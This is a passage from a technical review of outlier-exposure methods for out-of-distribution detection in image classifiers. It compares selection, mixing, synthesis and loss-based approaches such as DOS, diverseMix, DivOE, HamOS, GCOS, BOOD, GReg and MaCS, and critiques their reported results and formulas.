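The reported effects of DOS on classification accuracy also differ. Sharifi and colleagues found that, in one architecture, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.8% without outliers to 78.9%. Hofmann and colleagues measured 94.7% with DOS in a different architecture, and Jiang and colleagues saw almost no loss on CIFAR-100. The drop probably comes from the training set-up rather than from clustering, but anyone who adopts the method should check accuracy as well as detection.

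It is also unclear how much selection helps with near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Sharifi and colleagues measured a near-OOD FPR95 of 22.7% for DOS and 18.5% for GReg+. Wan and colleagues measured 19.8% for ordinary outlier exposure, which has no selection rule. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their detectors separately, but it shows no large benefit from clustering.

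### Selection rules since 2025

DOS selects outliers from different kinds of pool image. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) instead varies them by which ID classes they resemble. It deals with ID data in which a few "head" classes have many examples and the "tail" classes have few. For each candidate, the method adds up the model's softmax probabilities for the tail classes. A high total means the outlier resembles a tail class, and a low total means it resembles a head class. The method then selects equal numbers of these two types and of a third that resembles neither.

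This is closer to placing outliers around the ID data, because it ensures that some are near common classes and others near rare ones. The coverage is still coarse, because all the outliers that resemble common classes could be near just one of them.

A controlled test from a neighbouring field gives a reason for caution about hard outliers. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) trained a model to find targets among background clutter, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 pieces of clutter, choosing either the pieces that the original model scored as most like a target or random ones. Over three runs, choosing the most target-like pieces produced an average of 12 fewer false alarms than random selection, with an uncertainty of 139 either way. The only clear difference was in AUROC, which was 0.0013 higher with random selection.

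The paper suggests that the first model had already learned its training data too well. It separated targets from clutter in that data with an AUROC of 99.9%, so the few pieces it still had trouble separating weren't the kind that would be difficult in a new location. The same could happen to an OOD detector that has almost fitted its auxiliary pool, although this experiment used known targets rather than unfamiliar classes.

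### When a few outliers are enough

The strongest evidence against elaborate selection comes from anomaly detection, in which a model learns one kind of normal data and flags everything else. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary two-class network to separate one ImageNet class from random photographs, then tested it with 29 other classes as anomalies. The network beat the best earlier method, which had an average AUROC of 91.6%, with about 256 random outliers, and reached 97.7% with the full pool. An earlier version of part of this work, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), reported that 64 random images were enough to beat the best method of the time. The paper attributed this to images having structure at many scales, which makes each example unusually informative.

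Liznerski and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the geometric picture of coverage. A small sample of outliers generalised well on images. They had expected the same problem as in two dimensions, where a classifier trained on a few bunched outliers treats much of the remaining space as normal. Even outliers from a single class could work. For example, a network trained to separate cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images that weren't cars, although the test contained no beavers.

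Several differences limit how far this result applies to OOD detection. The normal data came from one class, whereas a CIFAR-100 detector has to enclose a hundred. When Liznerski and colleagues made the task more like OOD detection by treating all classes but one as normal, the network needed more outliers to perform well. Their detectors also had no class labels for the normal data and did not classify it.

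The test anomalies and the training outliers were both photographs of everyday things. A small random sample from such a pool isn't bunched like a single cluster, so it may cover the relevant sides quite well. The results are also AUROC values, which can be high even when FPR95 is high too.

The car and beaver result is harder to dismiss because its outliers did come from one class. It shows that a network can learn features from one contrast that work for many others. One class was enough for a decent detector, but performance rose as Liznerski and colleagues added more classes of outliers, in line with Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments on variety.

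When a detector trains on very few outliers, its performance depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Liznerski and colleagues ran an automated search for the best and worst single outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. The best gave the two-class network an average AUROC of 75.5%, and the worst gave 26.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The search used the test results, so it can't be used to choose outliers in practice. Outliers with colours similar to the normal images appeared more often among the worst choices, which suggests that closeness to the ID data may be a poor guide when outliers are few.

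Random photographs were less useful in their other tests. On Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits, the two-class network needed many outliers to perform well, as expected from the two-dimensional picture. On a set of manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws, its AUROC was only 66% even with a full pool of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 99% for the best specialised method. The number of photographs made almost no difference, because none of them resembled a damaged screw.

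## Adding variety when the pool is too narrow

If the pool has no images of some kind, no selection rule can add them to the training set, however carefully it clusters the pool, and the boundary may stay open where those images would lie. One remedy is to alter the existing outliers by mixing them or moving them closer to the ID data. The other is to generate new outliers, usually from the ID data alone.

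### More images or more kinds of image

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small pool does more harm than a narrow one. The ID data were CIFAR-100, and the pool was about 1.28 million downsized ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. In one set of runs, they kept all the categories and cut the number of images in steps to a tenth. In another, they held the pool at a tenth of its size, about 128,000 images, and cut the number of categories in steps to 100, so the number of images per category rose from about 128 to about 1,280.

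Detection stayed fairly stable as the number of images fell, but clearly worsened for every method as the number of categories fell. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same, but the newer experiment separates the effects of amount and variety more cleanly. It doesn't show why the lost categories mattered, because dropping 900 of them removes both some that lay on otherwise empty sides of the ID data and some that simply lay close to it.

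### The diverseMix bound

Yao and colleagues explain the result with a bound on a detector's error. Let $h$ be a detector that outputs 1 for ID and 0 for OOD, and let its error be the share of all test inputs that it gets wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $M$ training examples,

$$\text{error}(h)\le\hat\epsilon(h)+\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})+\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_{\text{test}}(h',h^*_{\text{ood}})+\mathcal R(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta$$

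Here $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of detectors with the lowest possible error on the training distribution, $h^*_{\text{aux}}$ is one of them, and $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ is a detector with the lowest possible error on the test distribution.

- The *empirical error* $\hat\epsilon(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong.
- The *reducible error* $\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})$ measures how much $h$ differs from an ideal detector for the training data, with most weight where the training and test densities differ most. It approaches zero as training succeeds.
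- The *distribution shift error*, the term with the supremum, is the largest disagreement on test data between $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ and any detector that is ideal for the training data. Longer training does not reduce it.
- The *complexity* $\mathcal R(\mathcal H)$ measures how well networks of this type could fit random labels.
- The square root allows for luck in the training sample. With 100,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it adds 0.4 percentage points.
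- The constant $\beta$ is four times the error of the best possible detector on the test data.

An open side of the boundary adds to the distribution shift error. Suppose half of the test inputs are ID and the rest form four groups of equal size, one on each side of the ID data. If all the training outliers come from one of these groups, a detector can be perfect on the training data and still accept the other three. The distribution shift error is then 37.5%, which is the three groups' share of the test inputs. Training outliers from two of the groups reduce it to 25%, and outliers from all four reduce it to zero.

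For their next theorem, Yao and colleagues call one outlier set more diverse than another if it contains everything in the other set plus at least one new category. A detector that is ideal for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one, so adding outliers can't enlarge $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$, the set of ideal detectors. The largest disagreement among those detectors therefore can't increase, and neither can the bound.

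This result compares upper bounds on the error, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The supremum describes the worst detector that fits the training data, and the detector that training produces may be much better. The bound can also be very loose. If even the best possible detector gets 10% of the test data wrong, $\beta$ alone adds 40 percentage points to the bound.

The definition of diversity also doesn't depend on where a new category lies. In the example with four groups, adding a second category of outliers on the same side as the first would make the set more diverse, but the distribution shift error would still be 37.5%. And the definition can't rank two pools unless one contains the other, so it is little help when choosing between pools.

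### Mixing two outliers

The practical proposal in the same paper, diverseMix, makes new outliers by blending pairs of old ones. It builds on mixup, a standard technique that averages two training images pixel by pixel. For each batch, diverseMix scores the outliers with the current model, pairs them at random and blends each pair:

$$\hat x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha\hat s_i,\,\alpha\hat s_j),\qquad \hat s_i=\frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T}+e^{S(x_j)/T}}$$

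The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from the Beta distribution, with mean $\hat s_i$. The outlier that the current model scores as more like ID data therefore tends to make up more of the blend, and a lower temperature $T$ strengthens this tendency. If the two scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring outlier makes up 62% of the blend on average with $T=10$, but 99% with $T=1$, so the outliers are barely mixed.

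The paper's theorem about mixing assumes that a blend of two categories belongs to neither, so that mixing adds something new. The proof also takes for granted that the blend is still an outlier, which is necessary because the theorem on variety allows only additions that lie outside the ID data.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how both can fail to help. If all the outliers lie around (4,0), every blend of two of them also lies around (4,0), and the other sides of the ID data stay open. Blends never leave the region that the outliers enclose. If the outliers form four clusters around the ID data, an equal blend of (4,0) and (−4,0) falls on (0,0), at the centre of the ID data. With random pairs and $\alpha=4$, about one in six blends of the cluster centres would fall within 2 units of (0,0).

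Mixing images pixel by pixel is less prone to this problem. A blend of a bridge and a teapot looks like a double exposure and seldom like a photograph of a trained class. Its features may also lie outside the region spanned by the features of the two originals. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether mixing helps. The table gives the average FPR95 on six test sets.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
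|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Ordinary mixup | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| diverseMix, $T=1$ | 5.4% | 15.6% |
| diverseMix, $T=10$ | 1.9% | 8.5% |

Mixing clearly helped. With $T=1$, where most blends would be nearly identical to one of their originals, the results were close to those for unaltered outliers. It is less certain how much weighting by score adds, because ordinary mixup and diverseMix also differed in how evenly they blended outliers. Ordinary mixup drew $\lambda$ from Beta(4,4), while diverseMix uses Beta(2,2) for two outliers with equal scores.

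Yao and colleagues argue that mixing works because it changes what an image shows. Adding noise to the outliers or blanking out patches leaves the subject unchanged, and these gave 19.9% and 19.1% on CIFAR-100, both worse than no alteration. But the paper gives two conflicting figures for random colour changes, 24.4% and 14.5%. If 14.5% is correct, an alteration that keeps the subject can also help a little.

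Training with this method took only 2.2 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.0 for the energy loss on unaltered outliers and 8.5 for POEM. The method also worked on text when it blended word embeddings instead of pixels, reducing average FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.3%. It doesn't make up for a narrow pool, though, since its results also worsened as the number of categories fell.

### Mixing and the gaps near the ID data

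A larger test used 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as the pool. The FPR95 figures below cover near-OOD and far-OOD test sets separately.

| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, top softmax probability | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| diverseMix | 59.8% | 48.6% |

Plain outlier exposure improved detection of near-OOD inputs but had no effect on far-OOD ones. Adding diverseMix improved far-OOD detection by more than six points, with no gain on near-OOD inputs. The near-OOD difference of 0.7 points is about as large as the variation between runs, so mixing probably did no harm there.

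Yao and colleagues suggest that the blends resemble far-OOD data more than near-OOD data. If so, mixing closes gaps in the detector's boundary that are farther from the ID data, but not those close to it. A blend of two unrelated photographs is unlikely to look like an unfamiliar breed of a familiar animal, for example. A detector that mistakes near-OOD inputs for ID data needs training outliers that resemble the ID data, and blending outliers with one another is a poor way to get them.

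### Moving outliers towards the ID data

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, move some of the outliers closer. Their method, DivOE, takes a share of each batch, half in some of the experiments, and changes each outlier in small steps that raise its loss:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+a\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}\big(x^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

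$L_{\text{out}}$ is the uniform-label loss, $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The loss is higher when the classifier is more confident, so each step makes the image look more like ID data to the current model. The network then trains on the altered and unaltered outliers together. ATOM makes similar changes to withstand attackers, while DivOE makes them to widen the pool. DivOE can also use several values of $\varepsilon$ at once to vary how far the images are moved.

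With Tiny ImageNet as the pool, DivOE had a lower FPR95 than plain outlier exposure on both CIFAR-100 (24.8% against 27.7%) and CIFAR-10 (11.7% against 13.8%). Adding it to five other methods, including greedy sampling and POEM, improved them too. In the runs that Yao and colleagues report, DivOE's advantage on CIFAR-100 was smaller (18.9% against 19.5%), and it did worse than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (11.4% against 9.7%).

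DivOE brings outliers closer to the ID data more than it spreads them around it. In the example with all the outliers around (4,0), the detector's score is $8-4x_1$, which rises only towards the left. Every altered outlier therefore moves left, towards the ID data, and none moves to the sides that have no outliers. In a real network the gradient differs from image to image, so the altered outliers may spread out more, but the method doesn't require this.

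The ablations show that the original outliers still matter. Altering the whole batch could make detection worse than altering none of it, and a very large $\varepsilon$ gave about the same results as plain outlier exposure.

### Mixing outliers with ID data

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), a method from 2023, blends outliers with ID images and softens the label in proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}},\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal U$$

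$\mathcal U$ gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes, a blend of 70% robin and 30% car has a target of 0.73 for robin and 0.03 for each other class. The network's confidence should then fall gradually from the ID data to the outliers. Each blend lies on the line between an ID example and an outlier, so the blends fill in the directions where outliers already exist.

MixOE was a poor choice for broad sets of classes. Zhu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 35.3% for MixOE and 27.7% for plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, and 70.1% and 61.9% on ImageNet. With 200 ImageNet classes, MixOE did better than outlier exposure on far-OOD inputs, at 50.5%, but much worse on near-OOD ones, at 68.4%. They point out that MixOE was designed for fine-grained tasks, such as telling an unfamiliar bird species from familiar ones.

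MixOE does well on such tasks. In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) trained networks on some species of bird, types of aircraft and species of butterfly, and used the rest as OOD inputs. They compared MixOE with a variant that blends the logits of the two images instead of their pixels. They also tested each method with a consistency term, which penalises any difference between the blended logits and the network's logits for the blended image. The table gives FPR95 with $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

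| | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Logit mixing | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| MixOE with consistency term | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Logit mixing with consistency term | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Logit mixing alone did worse than MixOE on all three datasets. One likely reason is that it only recombines the network's outputs for existing images and adds no new ones. With the consistency term, which brings back the blended images, logit mixing did better than plain MixOE. On the bird data, however, adding the term to MixOE reduced classification accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so differences of less than a percentage point may be noise.

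### Outliers made from the ID data

Generated outliers need no pool, so they suit cases like the factory recordings mentioned earlier. The generators of Lee et al. and Vernekar et al. produced whole images. The later VOS (2022) and NPOS (2023) produce only feature vectors, which takes much less computation. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each ID class and draws outliers from its tails. NPOS adds Gaussian noise to ID features at the edge of the data.

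VOS outliers should surround each class if the features are Gaussian, but real features often form long or irregular shapes. Plots in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) show some VOS outliers inside ID clusters and NPOS outliers bunched together.

Another limitation of artificial feature vectors is that they enter the network near its end, so they can't directly train the earlier layers to detect anything new. They could not have separated the cats and dogs whose features coincided in the test by Li and colleagues.

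### Chains of outliers between neighbouring classes

The method of Li and Zhang, HamOS, pays more attention to spread. It scales feature vectors to length one, so that they lie on a sphere, and then builds chains of outliers:

1. For each ID class, find the nearest other classes and start a chain midway between the two class centres.
2. Give the current point a random push and let it travel across the sphere, with a gradient that bends its path away from the two classes.
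3. Accept the new point according to the sampler's usual rule, but reject it if it looks too much like ID data.
4. Repeat from the current point, and use the points along the chain as outliers.

The sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard technique that treats the point as a moving particle. It draws points in proportion to their average distance from the two classes,

$$P^{\text{OOD}}(z)=\tfrac12\big(\|z-u_{(k)}\|+\|z-v_{(k)}\|\big)$$

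where $u_{(k)}$ and $v_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th nearest neighbours of $z$ in each class. A point twice as far away is only twice as likely, so the chains keep outliers at many distances and don't all run to the far side of the sphere. For the rejection rule, the method estimates the density of each ID class at the new point. The highest of these must not exceed its value at the start of the chain by more than a set factor.

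Every class has its own chains, so every class is guaranteed to have outliers nearby, which is not true of greedy sampling or DOS. But the chains start between classes, so the outward-facing sides of the ID data get outliers only if the chains travel that far.

Li and Zhang combine these outliers with CIDER's clustering loss, so CIDER alone is the most useful comparison. The figures are average FPR95.

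| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS did best throughout, but its lead over CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was three points or less. NPOS did worse than CIDER on those two datasets, so generating outliers does not always work better than forming tight clusters. The VOS result on CIFAR-10 is unreliable because it varied by 21 points between runs.

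### Directions in which the ID data barely vary

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, choose the direction and the distance of each outlier separately. For each ID class, their method, GCOS, finds the principal components of the features, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. It sets aside the leading components that together account for about 90% of the variance. Outliers go along the remaining directions, where even a small movement produces something unlike the ID data:

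$$z=\mu\pm r\,v$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the class, $v$ is a low-variance direction and $r$ is the distance. To choose $r$, the method uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is by counting distance along each component in units of the data's spread. It takes the 95th and 99th percentiles of this measure on held-out ID data, then draws $r$ at random between the values that would place $z$ at those percentiles.

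The outliers are thus about as unusual as the strangest few per cent of the ID data, but the two mostly don't overlap, because each outlier deviates in a single direction. If a class has 100 features that follow a Gaussian, the two percentiles are about 124 and 136. An outlier along one component then lies 11.2 to 11.7 standard deviations from the centre in that direction and at the centre in all the others. An ID input with the same measure deviates by about one standard deviation in each of the 100 directions.

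GCOS therefore controls how close its outliers are to a class well, but controls how much of the boundary they cover less well. It can use each low-variance direction in turn, which places outliers at many points around a class, or average them all into one direction, which places all of a class's outliers at two opposite spots. Neither version places outliers along the high-variance directions. In the paper's plots, GCOS outliers gathered on the far sides of two neighbouring classes, while VOS outliers also filled the space between them. GCOS and HamOS therefore cover different parts of the boundary.

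Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four near-OOD tasks: digits in the wrong colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defects in manufactured objects, and eye diseases outside the trained categories. GCOS had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 84.6% without outliers, 86.2% for VOS and 92.0% for NCIS, which generates images. For dog breeds, GCOS reduced FPR95 from 80% without outliers to zero, although VOS also reduced it to 5%. For eye diseases, FPR95 with GCOS was still 73%.

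For manufacturing defects, FPR95 was 23.1% with GCOS, 27.7% without outliers and 3.1% with NCIS. These are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test used only 65 images. If so, GCOS would have produced just three fewer false positives than using no outliers.

### Generating whole images

A generated image passes through the entire network, so it can also train the early layers. Recent methods produce such images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps.

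*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trains an image encoder whose features match the class-name embeddings that guide Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For each ID feature, it then counts the small gradient steps needed to change the predicted class. It keeps the 5% of features closest to a class boundary, pushes them across it and two steps beyond, and decodes the results into 100,000 images. DivOE uses the same kind of step, but starts with outliers and moves them towards the ID data.

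With CIFAR-100 as ID data, BOOD had an average FPR95 of 10.7%, against 40.3% for Dream-OOD, an earlier method that decodes features from low-density regions. With 100 ImageNet classes, the gap was much smaller (35.4% against 38.8%). BOOD's CIFAR-100 results also varied widely across test sets, with an FPR95 below 6% on four of them but 40.6% on Places365.

BOOD places its outliers between trained classes, so it covers the outward-facing sides of those classes only by chance. The method also relies on the assumption that a feature just across a boundary belongs to no class, which can be false when two classes are neighbours. For example, a CIFAR-100 maple feature pushed into the oak region may decode to an image of an oak.

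*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers a diffusion model as it generates each image. The model starts with a prompt for an ID class, such as "hen", and at each step a gradient from an ordinary classifier moves the image away from the ID data. One version of the gradient raises the image's energy, and another increases its distance from the nearest ID features. Small gradient steps leave images indistinguishable from ID data, and large ones produce images that are too easy to reject, so the method mixes 25 combinations of step sizes.

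This gives good control over distance but little over direction. Nothing pushes the generated pictures apart, and the energy gradient leads towards pictures that the classifier already scores low rather than towards the open sides, where it scores inputs too high.

With 100 ImageNet classes, GOOD had an average FPR95 of 17.7%, half that of BOOD. Most of the difference comes from a new detection score. With the usual energy score, the same outliers reduced FPR95 from 48.7% to 30.8%, less than five points better than BOOD. The new score sets its weights by comparing the whole test set with ID data, so a detector that receives one input at a time couldn't use it in that form.

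Mirzaei and colleagues, whose theorem shows the value of outliers on every side, also built RODEO, which generates outliers by editing ID images with a text-guided diffusion model. The prompts describe things related to the ID classes but different from them. Starting from ID images keeps the outliers close to the ID data, and varied prompts can move them in different directions. Coverage depends on the list of prompts, which a person can read and extend.

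### Outliers that land on the ID data

All these methods place outliers close to the ID data and can place some too close. Like ID images in the auxiliary pool, these outliers lower the scores of the ID data they affect. The threshold may then have to be lowered too, and closed sides of the boundary can open.

In an ablation, Liao and colleagues selected the ID features closest to a class boundary, as in their full method, but decoded them without pushing them across it. The resulting "outliers" were in effect ID images, and FPR95 rose from the full method's 10.7% to 99.6%. AUROC was 7.8%, so OOD inputs nearly always scored higher than ID ones. Pushing randomly chosen ID features across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.3%.

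Milder overlap is harder to recognise. On the manufacturing defects, VOS had an FPR95 of 70.8%, compared with 27.7% for the same network trained without outliers. Karzanov and Detyniecki do not establish why, but overlap is a plausible cause, because defective objects look almost the same as sound ones, which leaves little room between them for outliers.

The safeguards in these methods depend on how the network represents the ID data. HamOS estimates the ID density from the network's features, GCOS takes its percentiles from them, and BOOD uses the classifier's predictions to determine when a feature has left its class. Early in training, or for classes with few examples, that representation may be wrong. A person can inspect a sample of generated images before training. For feature vectors, the practical check is to compare the scores of held-out ID inputs, class by class, with and without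 the generated outliers. If a class's scores drop sharply, the outliers probably overlap with it.

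## Changing the loss so that each outlier constrains more of the score

Changing the loss alters what the network learns from each existing outlier, whereas using new outliers alters where training constrains the detector. The loss affects how a real network scores inputs between and beyond its training examples. An ideal detector would gain little from a different loss, because its score depends only on the densities of the ID data and the outliers.

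### Flattening the score around each example

Sharifi and colleagues argue that training only on the value of the score wastes information. Two outliers can have the same energy, well above the threshold for rejection, but if the energy falls steeply around one of them, the detector may accept a slightly different input nearby. Their method, GReg, therefore penalises the slope as well. For a small change from $x$ to $x'$,

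$$E(x')\approx E(x)+\nabla E(x)^\top(x'-x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla E(x)$ lists how fast the energy changes with each pixel. If the gradient is short, all inputs very close to $x$ have about the same energy as $x$. The penalty is the average length of the gradient over some of the training examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\mathbf 1[E(x)\le m_{\text{in}}]\,\|\nabla E(x)\|\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[\mathbf 1[E(x')\ge m_{\text{out}}]\,\|\nabla E(x')\|\big]$$

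$\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to examples whose energy is already acceptable. Flattening the score around an outlier that the network misclassifies as ID would spread the error to nearby points.

The energy loss, by contrast, acts only on examples with the wrong energy. An outlier whose energy is already above the margin $m_{\text{out}}$ adds nothing to this loss, but the penalty still flattens the score around it, so easy outliers keep some influence on training.

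If the energy never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance near an outlier $x'$, the detector must also reject every input within a radius of

$$r=\frac{E(x')-e}{L}$$

where $e$ is the energy at the threshold. For example, an outlier at $-4$ with a threshold at $-14$ and $L=5$ protects a radius of 2, and halving $L$ doubles it. The formula holds only as far out as the limit on the slope does. GReg measures the slope at the training example itself, and a ReLU network keeps that slope only within the linear region around the example, which may be tiny.

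### How much the penalty adds to sampling

Sharifi and colleagues tested the penalty with three ways of choosing outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 for a DenseNet, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and outliers chosen from the pool of 300,000 web images.

| Training | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Energy loss, no special selection | 64.4% | 56.3% |
| POEM | 59.3% | 47.9% |
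| Energy loss, clustered selection (GReg+) | 31.8% | 30.6% |

The penalty added 8 to 11 points without clustering but only about one point with it. Clustering and a longer training schedule evidently produced most of GReg+'s improvement. The penalty may also have less to correct when the outliers are already varied, but this is hard to tell because the training schedules differed.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped with all the losses tested, including uniform labels, where FPR95 fell from 21.8% to 18.8%. The results with ten ImageNet classes were mixed. Adding the penalty to the energy loss lowered FPR95 by about four points on each of two sets of scenes, but raised it from 18.4% to 29.5% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, and from 63.0% to 68.3% on textures. Average FPR95 worsened slightly, from 45.2% to 47.3%, while average AUROC improved from 88.6% to 90.1%.

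Shen and colleagues reran GReg with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured an FPR95 of 64.1%, compared with 66.9% for the energy loss alone and 61.9% for plain outlier exposure. GReg's result varied by more than four points between runs, so these differences are too small to rank the three methods.

### Why a flat score leaves the open sides open

An outlier's influence has to stop before it reaches the ID data. In the two-dimensional example with all the outliers around (4,0), the ID data is centred at (0,0), 4 units away. If the detector rejects everything within some radius of (4,0) and still accepts (0,0), that radius must be less than 4. The point (0,4) is 5.7 units from (4,0), so it stays outside the rejected region.

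The penalty could even help to keep the boundary open on sides of the ID data without outliers, because it also flattens the score around ID examples. The energy loss forces the energy to rise somewhere between the ID examples and the outliers, but on a side without outliers the energy can stay at the ID level without increasing either the energy loss or the penalty.

The distances between images limit the penalty further. Two photographs of the same kind of scene can be far apart pixel by pixel, so a score that is flat around one may not stay flat as far as the other. The penalty mostly protects against small alterations of known outliers. Detecting new kinds of OOD input still requires training outliers of those kinds, which is a reason to combine the penalty with clustered selection.

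### Score explosion

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-distribution detection by enforcing confidence margin*, focus on how outlier scores compare with ID scores. They use the term "score explosion" for cases where an OOD input gets a higher top softmax probability than an ID input. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and iSUN scenes as OOD inputs, their box plots show that the two sets of scores overlap heavily for an ordinary classifier and still overlap noticeably after outlier exposure.

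With uniform labels, an outlier's loss doesn't depend on the scores of the ID images. An outlier with a top probability of 0.5 has the same loss whether the ID images in the batch score 0.9 or 0.4, although the scores overlap only in the second case. The proposed method, MaCS (margin-bounded confidence scores), compares ID images and outliers directly. Each batch contains 128 of each, which gives 16,384 pairs. The stated aim is to penalise pairs in which the outlier scores higher and to keep a minimum margin between the two groups.

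The printed formula does something else. Let $a_i$ be the top softmax probability of the $i$-th ID image and $b_j$ that of the $j$-th outlier, with $N$ of each. The paper defines the maximum confidence difference (MCD) and a penalty $W$ as

$$\text{MCD}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\,a_i-b_j)^2,\qquad W=\max(0,\,m-\text{MCD})$$

and adds $0.5\,W$ to the usual outlier exposure loss. A pair in which the outlier outscores the ID image has a negative difference, so the formula sets its contribution to zero. The paper describes this step as penalising the pair, but in a loss of this form it removes the pair. The other pairs lower $W$ by moving further apart, and the ones with the widest gaps have the strongest gradients.

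Suppose a batch has two ID images scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and two outliers scoring 0.8 and 0.1. The outlier at 0.8 scores higher than the ID image at 0.6, which is a score explosion. The MCD is 0.45, so a margin of $m=0.5$ leaves a penalty of 0.05. Lowering the easy outlier from 0.1 to 0.04 raises the MCD to 0.53 and removes the penalty, but the score explosion remains.

The scale is also wrong for the margins in the experiments, which run from 0 to 0.9. The formula divides a double sum of $N^2$ terms by $N$, so with $N=128$ an average gap of 0.084 between ID images and outliers is enough to remove the penalty even at $m=0.9$. Hein and colleagues measured gaps of 0.12 on house numbers and 0.15 on smoothed noise for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without outlier training. As printed, the penalty would be zero almost all the time and MaCS would be the same as outlier exposure.

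Yet Tamang and colleagues report that results changed with the margin, and that their penalty clearly beat an ordinary classifier even without the outlier exposure term. So the experiments probably used a different loss from the printed one. The same formula appears in an earlier paper on the method by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so it isn't a slip introduced in the journal version.

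In one place the text subtracts the ID score from the outlier score instead. Reversing the difference in the formula wouldn't fix it, because a larger MCD lowers the penalty, so the loss would then reward score explosions. A standard pairwise loss that matches the stated aim is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,m-(a_i-b_j)\big)^2$$

With $m=0.5$, the loss is 0.49 for the pair scoring 0.6 and 0.8, and zero for the pair scoring 0.9 and 0.1. Anyone who wants to use MaCS should check the loss in the released code before copying the formula. The published results may not apply to this corrected version.

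### How the best margin was chosen

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and a WideResNet, MaCS had an average FPR95 of 41.5% at a fixed margin of 0.5, compared with 42.1% for outlier exposure. With the best margin for each setting, the figure was 37.5%. (The paper describes its FPR95 as counting wrongly rejected ID images, so these figures are comparable only with one another.)

Tamang and colleagues found the best margins by training with each value from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and comparing average results on the five OOD test sets. The 37.5% is therefore the best of ten results on the same data used to evaluate the method. Someone training a detector for unknown inputs couldn't choose a margin this way, so 41.5% is the fairer figure. It is 0.6 points better than outlier exposure, a difference about the size of the reported error.

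The best margin for CIFAR-100 was 0.8 or 0.9 with all four network architectures, so the choice doesn't look like pure luck. A fixed margin of 0.8 might have done well, but this needs testing on OOD sets that weren't used to choose it. The fixed margin of 0.5 was unreliable across architectures. With a DenseNet, it raised FPR95 from 52.7% to 56.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.9% to 18.4% on CIFAR-10.

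Even the best margin helped on only some test sets. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 52.8% to 39.8% on iSUN and from 42.0% to 32.7% on house numbers. It stayed at 51% on Places365 and rose from 14.9% to 18.4% on cropped LSUN scenes. Comparing more pairs of scores doesn't give the network examples of the kinds of image missing from its pool.

### Softer labels for outliers

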